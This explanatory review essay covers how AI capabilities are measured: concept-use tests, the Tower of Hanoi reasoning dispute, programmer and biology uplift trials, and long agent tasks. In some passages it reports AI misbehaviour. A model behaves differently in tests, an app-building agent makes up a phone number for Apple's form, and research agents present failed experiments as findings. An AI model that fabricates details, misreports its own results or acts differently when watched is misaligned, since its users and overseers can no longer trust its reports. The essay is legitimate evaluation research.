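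Testers can apply the same logic by rewording a test item. They change names, labels or phrasing that shouldn't affect the answer, and check whether accuracy falls. Jo and Wilson's rewordings were a test of this kind.

A matched control task changes only the feature that should affect the answer. In one test for children, someone moves a girl's marble while she is away, and the right answer is that she will look for it where she left it. In the control story, she watches the move, so she will look in the new place. A system that always names the first hiding place passes the original test but fails the control.

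Both of these controls guard against overestimating a system, but testers can also underestimate one when a task makes demands unrelated to the ability in question. Burden's example is a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read. Psychologists who study infants avoid a similar problem by recording where the infants look instead of asking them questions. For a language model, the unrelated demand may be an unusual answer format or a very long answer. Whether a demand is unrelated depends on the claim being tested. Length is relevant, for example, if the claim is that a model can write out a thousand steps without a mistake.

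### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the pupil could recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when the same assumption is safe for a language model. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct interpretation. A keystone is a small set of questions S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere:

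if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

On this account, exams can be short because people misunderstand concepts in only a few typical ways, which good questions rule out. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may answer every such question correctly and still get other cases wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend.

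Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. Each model first defined a concept, then had to decide whether examples fitted it, produce its own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

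The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they got 40% of the generation tasks, 40% of the editing tasks and about 27.5% of the classification tasks wrong. The published figure for classification is 0.55 because it is scaled so that 1 means guessing, which gets half the answers wrong. Requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, only modestly improved its success on further examples.

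Some models were also inconsistent. When the researchers showed GPT-4o its own examples in a new conversation and asked whether they fitted the concept, its answers often contradicted what it had been asked to produce. Its inconsistency score was 0.64, where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is the score expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, scored 0.03.

A second, automated procedure started from exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them, and graded the answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time (0.62 on the scale where guessing scores 1). Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve a wrong answer without anyone noticing. But the bound isn't strict, because a model that understands a concept could still make an occasional grading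 mistake.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. No people took the same tests, and the judgement that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes rests on examples. Pupils sometimes learn definitions by heart, which is why teachers also set exercises. The results do show that a correct definition was weak evidence that these seven models could use a concept. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that existing benchmarks are invalid, because many benchmarks consist of exercises and newer models may behave differently.

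### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The researchers used puzzles because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules and check every move with a program.

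In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023. Checker Jumping has n red and n blue checkers in a row with one gap. The player swaps the two colours by sliding and jumping checkers, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a target pattern.

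The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero for both kinds of model. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although most of their token budget remained. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

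*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, identified a plain mistake in the original study. The study had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from the revised paper. They replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

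Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the puzzle on which the models Apple tested had failed. It also solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeatedly, without anyone leaving their own agent. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves are safe. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

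Lawsen also objected that long solutions don't fit into a model's answer. At about ten tokens a move, the Tower of Hanoi needs

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens

which is about 41,000 for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. The limit was 64,000, so nobody could have passed with 13 disks or more, and Apple's revised paper leaves out everything above 12. But the models were already failing at eight or nine disks, which need about 2,600 and 5,100 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models choose to stop early, because they often write that the full list would be too long.

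If a model merely stopped early, all the moves it wrote should be correct. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, so those failures were errors. However, the researchers analysed only answers in the requested format, which may have excluded some answers in which the model gave up.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) later counted both kinds of failure by giving six models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks, all within the models' token limits. A panel of language models checked the reasoning behind each failure for statements that the task was too long for the model. Such statements appeared in 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 11% of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Lawsen's explanation therefore fits many of the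 failures of the first two models, which Apple had also tested, but few of the failures of the other two.

A model that gives up might also have failed if it had continued, so these percentages don't show how many puzzles the models could have solved. Igbinedion and colleagues found some evidence on this by further training a model on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no complaints about length. Such complaints became less than half as common, and accuracy improved more than it did after training on all correct solutions. This suggests that learning to continue helped beyond whatever the model learned from seeing puzzles solved.

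### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen avoided the need for a long answer by asking models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so with very high accuracy, though Lawsen calls the test preliminary because it had few trials. The program is a standard exercise for students, so a model could have remembered it, and Shojaee and colleagues object to programs for this reason. They compare a model writing a program to a student asking to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands.

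Both results fit the idea that the models had the method but couldn't reliably carry it out over hundreds of moves. That would explain why they could write the program and why giving them the method in the prompt didn't help. It leaves open what goes wrong during the moves.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) propose that a model with a general procedure should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while a sudden collapse is a sign of pattern-matching. Their formula undermines this test. If a model gets each move right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of solving a puzzle of L moves is p^L. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi with p at 99.9%.

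| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate per move is enough to make the success rate fall steeply. A system that followed the right procedure throughout but slipped once in a thousand moves would seem to collapse between eight and twelve disks.

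*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation with two controls. It keeps the number of disks at ten and asks for only the first c moves, so the answer gets longer as c increases but the puzzle stays the same. It also labels the disks in random order, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. Accuracy still fell as c increased, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. The good fit doesn't prove that such errors cause the collapse, but it shows that the collapse can be explained without assuming a breakdown in reasoning.

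Random slips can't fully explain the failures, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If the chance of a slip were the same at every move, mistakes shouldn't come earlier in larger puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position at each stage, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. That rules out the length of a single answer as the cause, but errors could still accumulate from one stage to the next. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving the same disks back and forth without making progress.

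*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) measured the error rate at individual moves. Each request gave the model only the best strategy and the current position, and asked for one move. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at any move. Repeating each request and taking a majority vote can remove most of these errors. In Checker Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but at a few positions in the larger puzzles the model was wrong more than half the time. With enough repetitions, the wrong move wins the vote at those positions, so voting makes the errors almost certain.

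The difficult positions varied from model to model, so the difficulty doesn't seem to be inherent in the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of them by having the model work out several moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. With that method, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. The models Apple tested had collapsed on puzzles with four of each colour, which take 24 moves.

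Unaided models from late 2025 still had limits. Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and report sharp declines on nine kinds of puzzle. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, which completed nearly all of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning. Apple's results justify the claim that particular models couldn't reliably write out long solutions without help in the set-ups tested. The claim that reasoning models face a fundamental barrier would need evidence that the failures persist in better models and set-ups, but in Checker Jumping the limit has already moved a long way.

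### Evidence from inside the model

A model's written reasoning is part of its output and not necessarily a record of how it reached its answer. Igbinedion and colleagues cite research in which written reasoning was only loosely connected to the process that produced the answer. Researchers who want more direct evidence study the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next.

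Successful probes, such as those that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, show that the activations contain certain information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, finding a map in a driver's car doesn't show that she used it to find her way.

To show that, researchers have to intervene. For example, a network might add two-digit numbers, and a probe might be able to tell from some of its activations whether a sum requires a carry. The network answers 95 to 36 + 59, where the units add up to 15 and a ten is carried. It answers 83 to 32 + 51, where nothing is carried. The researcher records the activations that seem to represent the carry in 32 + 51. She then runs 36 + 59 again, replaces the original activations with the recorded ones, and leaves everything else alone.

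If the network uses those activations to carry, it should now lose the ten and answer 85, and moving the activations in the other direction should turn 83 into 93. If it has memorised the sum and doesn't use them, it should still answer 95. An answer that is wrong by exactly ten is good evidence that the network uses them to carry, because general damage to the network would produce various wrong answers. As a control, the researcher can transfer the activations from another sum that requires a carry, such as 27 + 45, which should leave 95 unchanged. She would then repeat the procedure with many other sums.

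An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the network may not use the altered activations, or it may have a second route to the answer that takes over when the first is blocked. A very large change can also push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, where its behaviour may show little about how it usually works.

Hua and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to stop it from behaving differently in tests. A probe alone couldn't have shown that this activity affected the behaviour.

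A network that uses a meaningful internal quantity may still not have found the most general rule. Ptolemy's astronomy used combinations of circles to predict the planets' positions, accurately enough to stay in use for more than a thousand years, but it contained no law of gravity and didn't explain falling stones or tides. A network could likewise make very accurate predictions on data like its training data and fail when conditions change. To find out whether it has learned the general law, the tester has to try cases where that law and a more limited rule give different answers, and look for the law's quantities among the activations that affect the output.

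Even a careful intervention on how a network adds numbers covers only one small operation. Programming or medical diagnosis probably depends on many operations, and explaining a few of them doesn't show that the rest are equally general. Even in addition, a network that carries correctly with two-digit numbers might use a different method with ten-digit ones.

The difficulty grows when the model is part of an agent that works for hours with tools. Some of what determines the agent's success is then in its notes, the files it edits, or the messages that several models exchange. An experiment on one model's activations doesn't measure these. Outsiders often can't do the experiment, because companies usually give access only to a model's inputs and outputs. Shojaee and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work.

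A sound mechanism also doesn't guarantee that a system will do a job well. A system that adds perfectly will still produce inaccurate accounts if it takes the figures from last year's invoices. Evidence about mechanisms can support the claim that a system will add new sums correctly, but whether it can keep a firm's books also depends on the records, the software and the people who check the results.

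### Whether the process matters if the answers are right

Many users would say they need a system to succeed reliably and don't care how it does so. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and employers hire people without knowing how their brains work. If a language model solves the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program, a customer who wanted the solution has it. Apple's ban on tools makes sense for studying unaided reasoning but would be pointless for testing a product.

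Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) take the opposite position in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a language model only moves from one fragment of text to the next according to learned probabilities, and that nothing checks whether a statement is true. In their view, larger models therefore become more convincing without knowing any more. But their description leaves open how the network calculates the probabilities. A network that does addition by carrying correctly, then gives the right digit a probability of 1, also fits this description. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model uses a general procedure for a particular task.

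Relying on past success alone is most justified when future tasks closely resemble many past ones, because a shortcut that has worked thousands of times will probably work again under the same conditions. In the aspirin example, doctors had extensive experience with similar patients. A new kind of task has no such record, so evidence that the model uses a general procedure gives the user a reason to expect success that past scores alone don't provide.

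It isn't always obvious which tasks are similar. When Pushkin and Abbé used majority votes on single moves, GPT-5.2 solved every Checker Jumping puzzle with 14 checkers of each colour and 96% of those with 16. It solved none with 15, although anyone who saw only the other results would have expected it to do well. Measurements at each move showed that it failed because the solution with 15 passes through a few positions where the model usually chooses the wrong move.

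## Field trials, real projects and observed use

Whether an AI system will help an accountant depends on the accountant as well as the system. She has to ask for the right thing, notice mistakes and fit the output into the rest of her work. Researchers can study this by measuring how well people work with AI in real jobs. They can also give an AI system a real job to do on its own and follow the work until it is finished.

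### What uplift is

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Nobody can do the same task for the first time in both ways, so researchers compare averages:

uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get the AI. Skill, effort and everything else then differ between the groups only by chance, so a difference in results too large to be due to chance is evidence that the AI caused it.

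Uplift can be small even when the system can do the task alone. Suppose a system drafts a certain kind of contract correctly 80% of the time. A lawyer who succeeds 95% of the time has little to gain from it. A student who succeeds 10% of the time could gain 70 percentage points by handing in the system's draft. But he might gain nothing if he words the request badly or replaces a correct clause with a wrong one. Uplift can also be large when the system can't do the task alone, because the person may supply what it lacks.

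People in a trial's comparison group still have books and search engines, so the trial measures what AI adds to those. Most trials also let people in the AI group use AI without requiring it, so the average result for that group includes people who hardly use it.

### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR measured uplift among 16 programmers who regularly work on large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. The programmers listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 jobs, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used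 Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Listing the jobs beforehand matters because AI can inflate other measures of output. A programmer who writes longer code, or splits one change into three, seems to produce more without getting more done.

The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The programmers misjudged the tool's effect even though they knew their work well. Their forecasts of how long each job would take correlated with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

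In the raw data, jobs with AI took 34% longer. By chance, the jobs in the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this, which lowered the estimate to 19%. Chance differences between groups can affect the results of a small trial this much.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting, and checking results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects, the size of those projects, and the AI's lack of information about unwritten conventions. They think AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

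The slowdown doesn't show that the models couldn't do the work. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution to tasks from some of the same projects, but usually left out things like documentation or important tests. A programmer who could have written the core quickly would save little time and still have to finish the rest.

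METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up, because reluctance to work without AI affected who took part and which jobs they included. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some jobs for the same reason. One participant finished none of the jobs that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

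Holding back jobs from a trial distorts the estimate of how much time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that each take two hours without AI. AI would halve the time on five and make no difference to the rest, cutting her total from 20 hours to 15, or by 25%. If she withholds four of the jobs that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 12 hours without AI and 11 with it, and the researchers will measure a saving of only 8%.

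METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low. The problem gets worse as the tools improve, because the programmers who benefit most are the least willing to give them up. Higher pay and shorter trials might help. METR could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop programmers from choosing tasks to suit the condition, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

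### Novices in a biology laboratory

METR's trial studied experts, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so those filters can't explain the outcome.

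Hong and colleagues' preregistered main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded at all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was imprecise because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the low rate that occurred, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models had no effect.

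Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of people without them (P = 0.059). The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the language model group completed each of 21 of those steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

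Given the pooled estimate, models from mid-2025 are unlikely to give people like these a very large benefit on average. The estimate is weaker evidence about the most skilled or determined amateurs, who may matter more to a regulator, and is not direct evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended, and they warn against using the results to estimate the worst case.

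### Output in a company and on GitHub

Researchers can study the records of people who use AI as they please, without asking anyone to give it up. These records can cover thousands of people over several years. But people choose when to start using AI, and they may start just as something else changes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that is reviewed before it becomes part of the product. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

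Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a developer's output with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while such colleagues go from 20 to 24. The estimated effect is

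(30 / 20) / (24 / 20) = 1.25

or a 25% increase. The method assumes that without AI her output would have changed in the same proportion as theirs. Output was flat in the months before developers adopted AI, which supports the assumption, but it could still fail if a developer starts an ambitious project and takes up AI in the same month.

The main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest grew with experience. This growth is harder to interpret because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code. The estimate also depends on the method. When He and colleagues treated adoption as a single step, their baseline method gave an increase of about 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted gave about 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically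 significant at the 5% level.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The larger change was in how the company checked the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure misses many defects. A merged pull request in 2026 is weaker evidence of good work than one in 2024, because a person is less likely to have reviewed it.

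The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Even there, adopting the tools raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, covered only large, mature projects, so it can't show whether the results would have been better in newer ones.

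Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied the effects of AI tools from writing code to publishing a product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

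| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So a 180% increase in commits came with only a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks. AI can write code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it and decide what to publish. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage of work in which the two have equal weight, that elasticity gives

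output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code coming in and H is the human effort at that stage. If both start at 1, output is 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26.

These estimates also come from people who chose to adopt AI. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI and compared their autocomplete results with those of an earlier field experiment. Their data come mainly from public projects, so the results may not apply to software that companies write for their own use. They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A whole marketplace has no comparison group, so nobody can say what use would have been without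 AI. The new apps may be poor, or users may take longer to find them.

Older data give a much smaller effect. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in 30 million commits. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this raised output by 3.6%, with the gains going to experienced developers. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, the 29% figure is for the end of 2024, before agents were in wide use. Daniotti's paper came out more than a year later, so a reader who took it to describe 2026 would probably underestimate the effect.

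### One long task, studied closely

Open-world evaluations examine what an AI system can do by itself on a job that takes days, which counts of pull requests don't show. Kapoor and colleagues use the term for studies of one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. Researchers may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and they read the record of its actions closely instead of relying on a score.

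Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. They can be too high because benchmarks leave out much of the confusion of real work, and because a task precise enough for a program to mark is also precise enough for a developer to train on. A model may therefore become very good at such tasks without improving as much at vaguer ones. Scores can be too low because testers who run hundreds of tasks can't spend much on each one or step in whenever an agent gets stuck on something trivial. By contrast, Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a single project in which its agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine.

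Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and once because the agent had lost track of login details it already had.

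The record includes details that a pass mark would leave out. The agent made up a telephone number to fill in Apple's form. The app has a sound switch that does nothing. Building and submitting the app cost $25, while checking whether Apple had replied cost about $975.

One success is good evidence that something is possible, but weak evidence of how often it would happen. At 95% confidence, one success in a single attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. A study with one run per agent also can't rank agents, because luck may affect the results more than the difference between the models does. The more people help an agent, the harder it is to tell what the agent did itself.

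*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to scientific work. The study took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and credits for running experiments to find an answer and write its own paper. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

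Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the accepted ones.

The agents did all the engineering, apart from one software bug that Kirgis and colleagues fixed. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like the researchers' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave them up quickly and presented the failures as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the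 flaws that the researchers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also had no comparison group of people who tried to answer the same questions in six days. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the harness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, two papers can't support a general claim that agents are unable to do original research. The evidence that these agents could handle the engineering is much stronger, because they did it in both projects.

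Real-world incidents can also prove what an AI system is able to do, since a system that caused a harm was able to cause it, at least under those conditions.

### Why field results clash with benchmark scores

Many of these results look poor beside benchmark scores from the same period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in METR's first trial, had reached 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified with heavy elicitation. Hong and colleagues cite tests in which language models outperformed experts at planning and correcting laboratory procedures. Agents have beaten expert results at speeding up the training of small language models, a task similar to those Kirgis and colleagues set.

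One reason is that benchmark tests and project maintainers judge code differently. METR (2026) had software project maintainers review AI-written solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because a human programmer could have responded to the reviewers' comments and the agents had no chance to.

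Suppose, then, that an agent passes the tests on 60% of jobs and that half of those solutions are good enough to use, which leaves 30%. A programmer needs a time T to do a job by hand and a time r to instruct the agent and check its work. If the solution is unusable, she does the job herself from the beginning. With a probability p that the solution is usable, her average time is

r + (1 − p)T

Suppose a programmer would take time T to do a job alone, spends time r instructing an agent and checking its work, and does the job herself if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, she takes r + (1 − p)T on average, which is less than T only if r is less than pT. For a two-hour job and a p of 30%, the agent saves time only if instructing and checking take less than 36 minutes. If they take 40, she averages 124 minutes, slightly longer than she would take alone. An agent with a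 respectable benchmark score can therefore slow a programmer down, particularly in mature projects, where standards are high and an experienced programmer is already fast.

Part of the gap between benchmark scores and results in the biology trial probably comes from who asks the questions. Experts write the benchmark questions using the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognize a wrong answer. Four in ten of the people with language models never uploaded a picture of their work, and people in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have closed the gap.

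Research lacks a ready-made measure of success. When agents speed up the training of a small model, they can try hundreds of changes and keep whatever improves the score. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they accepted answers that were inadequate.

Field results can also go out of date faster than people would expect from benchmark scores. Suppose that, in the example of the two-hour job, a newer model raises the share of usable solutions from 30% to 60% and checking still takes 40 minutes. The average time falls from 124 minutes to 88, so the programmer goes from losing four minutes on each job to saving 32. A trial that began before the newer model came out would still show a slowdown.

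## Forecasts and human judgements of capability

Nobody can test an AI system on every task, or test one that doesn't exist yet, so people have to project from what they have seen. A lawyer who has seen a system draft one good contract has to decide whether to trust it with a will, and a government has to decide now how to prepare for what systems might do in two years. Researchers have begun to measure how well people make these projections.

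### How people generalize from one answer

A teacher who sees a pupil fail to add two fractions will expect her to struggle with algebra. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, tested whether people reason about AI in the same way. They gave 414 questions from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schoolchildren, to people online and to ChatGPT. People answered 67% correctly and ChatGPT 82%, but the questions that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the other questions.

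In the main experiment, 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would do on particular questions, and 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do. On average, the first group expected ChatGPT to get 80% right, which was nearly correct. But they expected it to do better on questions that are easy for people, so their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results. Predictions about people explained 39% of the variation in people's results.

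Dreyfuss and Raux explain this with a model similar to item response theory. People assume that the person or machine answering has some level of ability, that harder questions lower the chance of success, and that what is hard for people is hard for the machine. Suppose that strong students get 96% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak students get 80% and 20% right. An observer who initially thinks a student has a 50% chance of being strong should lower that estimate to 17% after one failure on an easy question, because weak students fail easy questions five times as often. A failure on a hard question should lower it only to 33%. A success should raise it to 75% if the question was hard, but only to 55% if it was easy.

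People's beliefs about ChatGPT followed this pattern after they saw one of its answers. Failing an easy question counted heavily against it, and answering a hard one correctly counted heavily in its favour. The question's difficulty mattered more after successes than after failures, so people may be at least as likely to overrate a system for one impressive answer as to dismiss it for one silly mistake. In a later version of the paper, *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux also report signs of the pattern in a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice.

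They work out what would happen to a firm that takes AI's success at one task as a sign of its ability at the others. The firm never settles on using AI for only the tasks that AI does better than people. It adopts AI too late and then uses it too widely.

Human difficulty is sometimes a good guide to what AI can do, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim otherwise. METR's time horizons rely on a similar assumption, that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and models succeed less often on the METR tasks that take people longer. ChatGPT's results on school mathematics are an early case in which human difficulty did not predict its performance.

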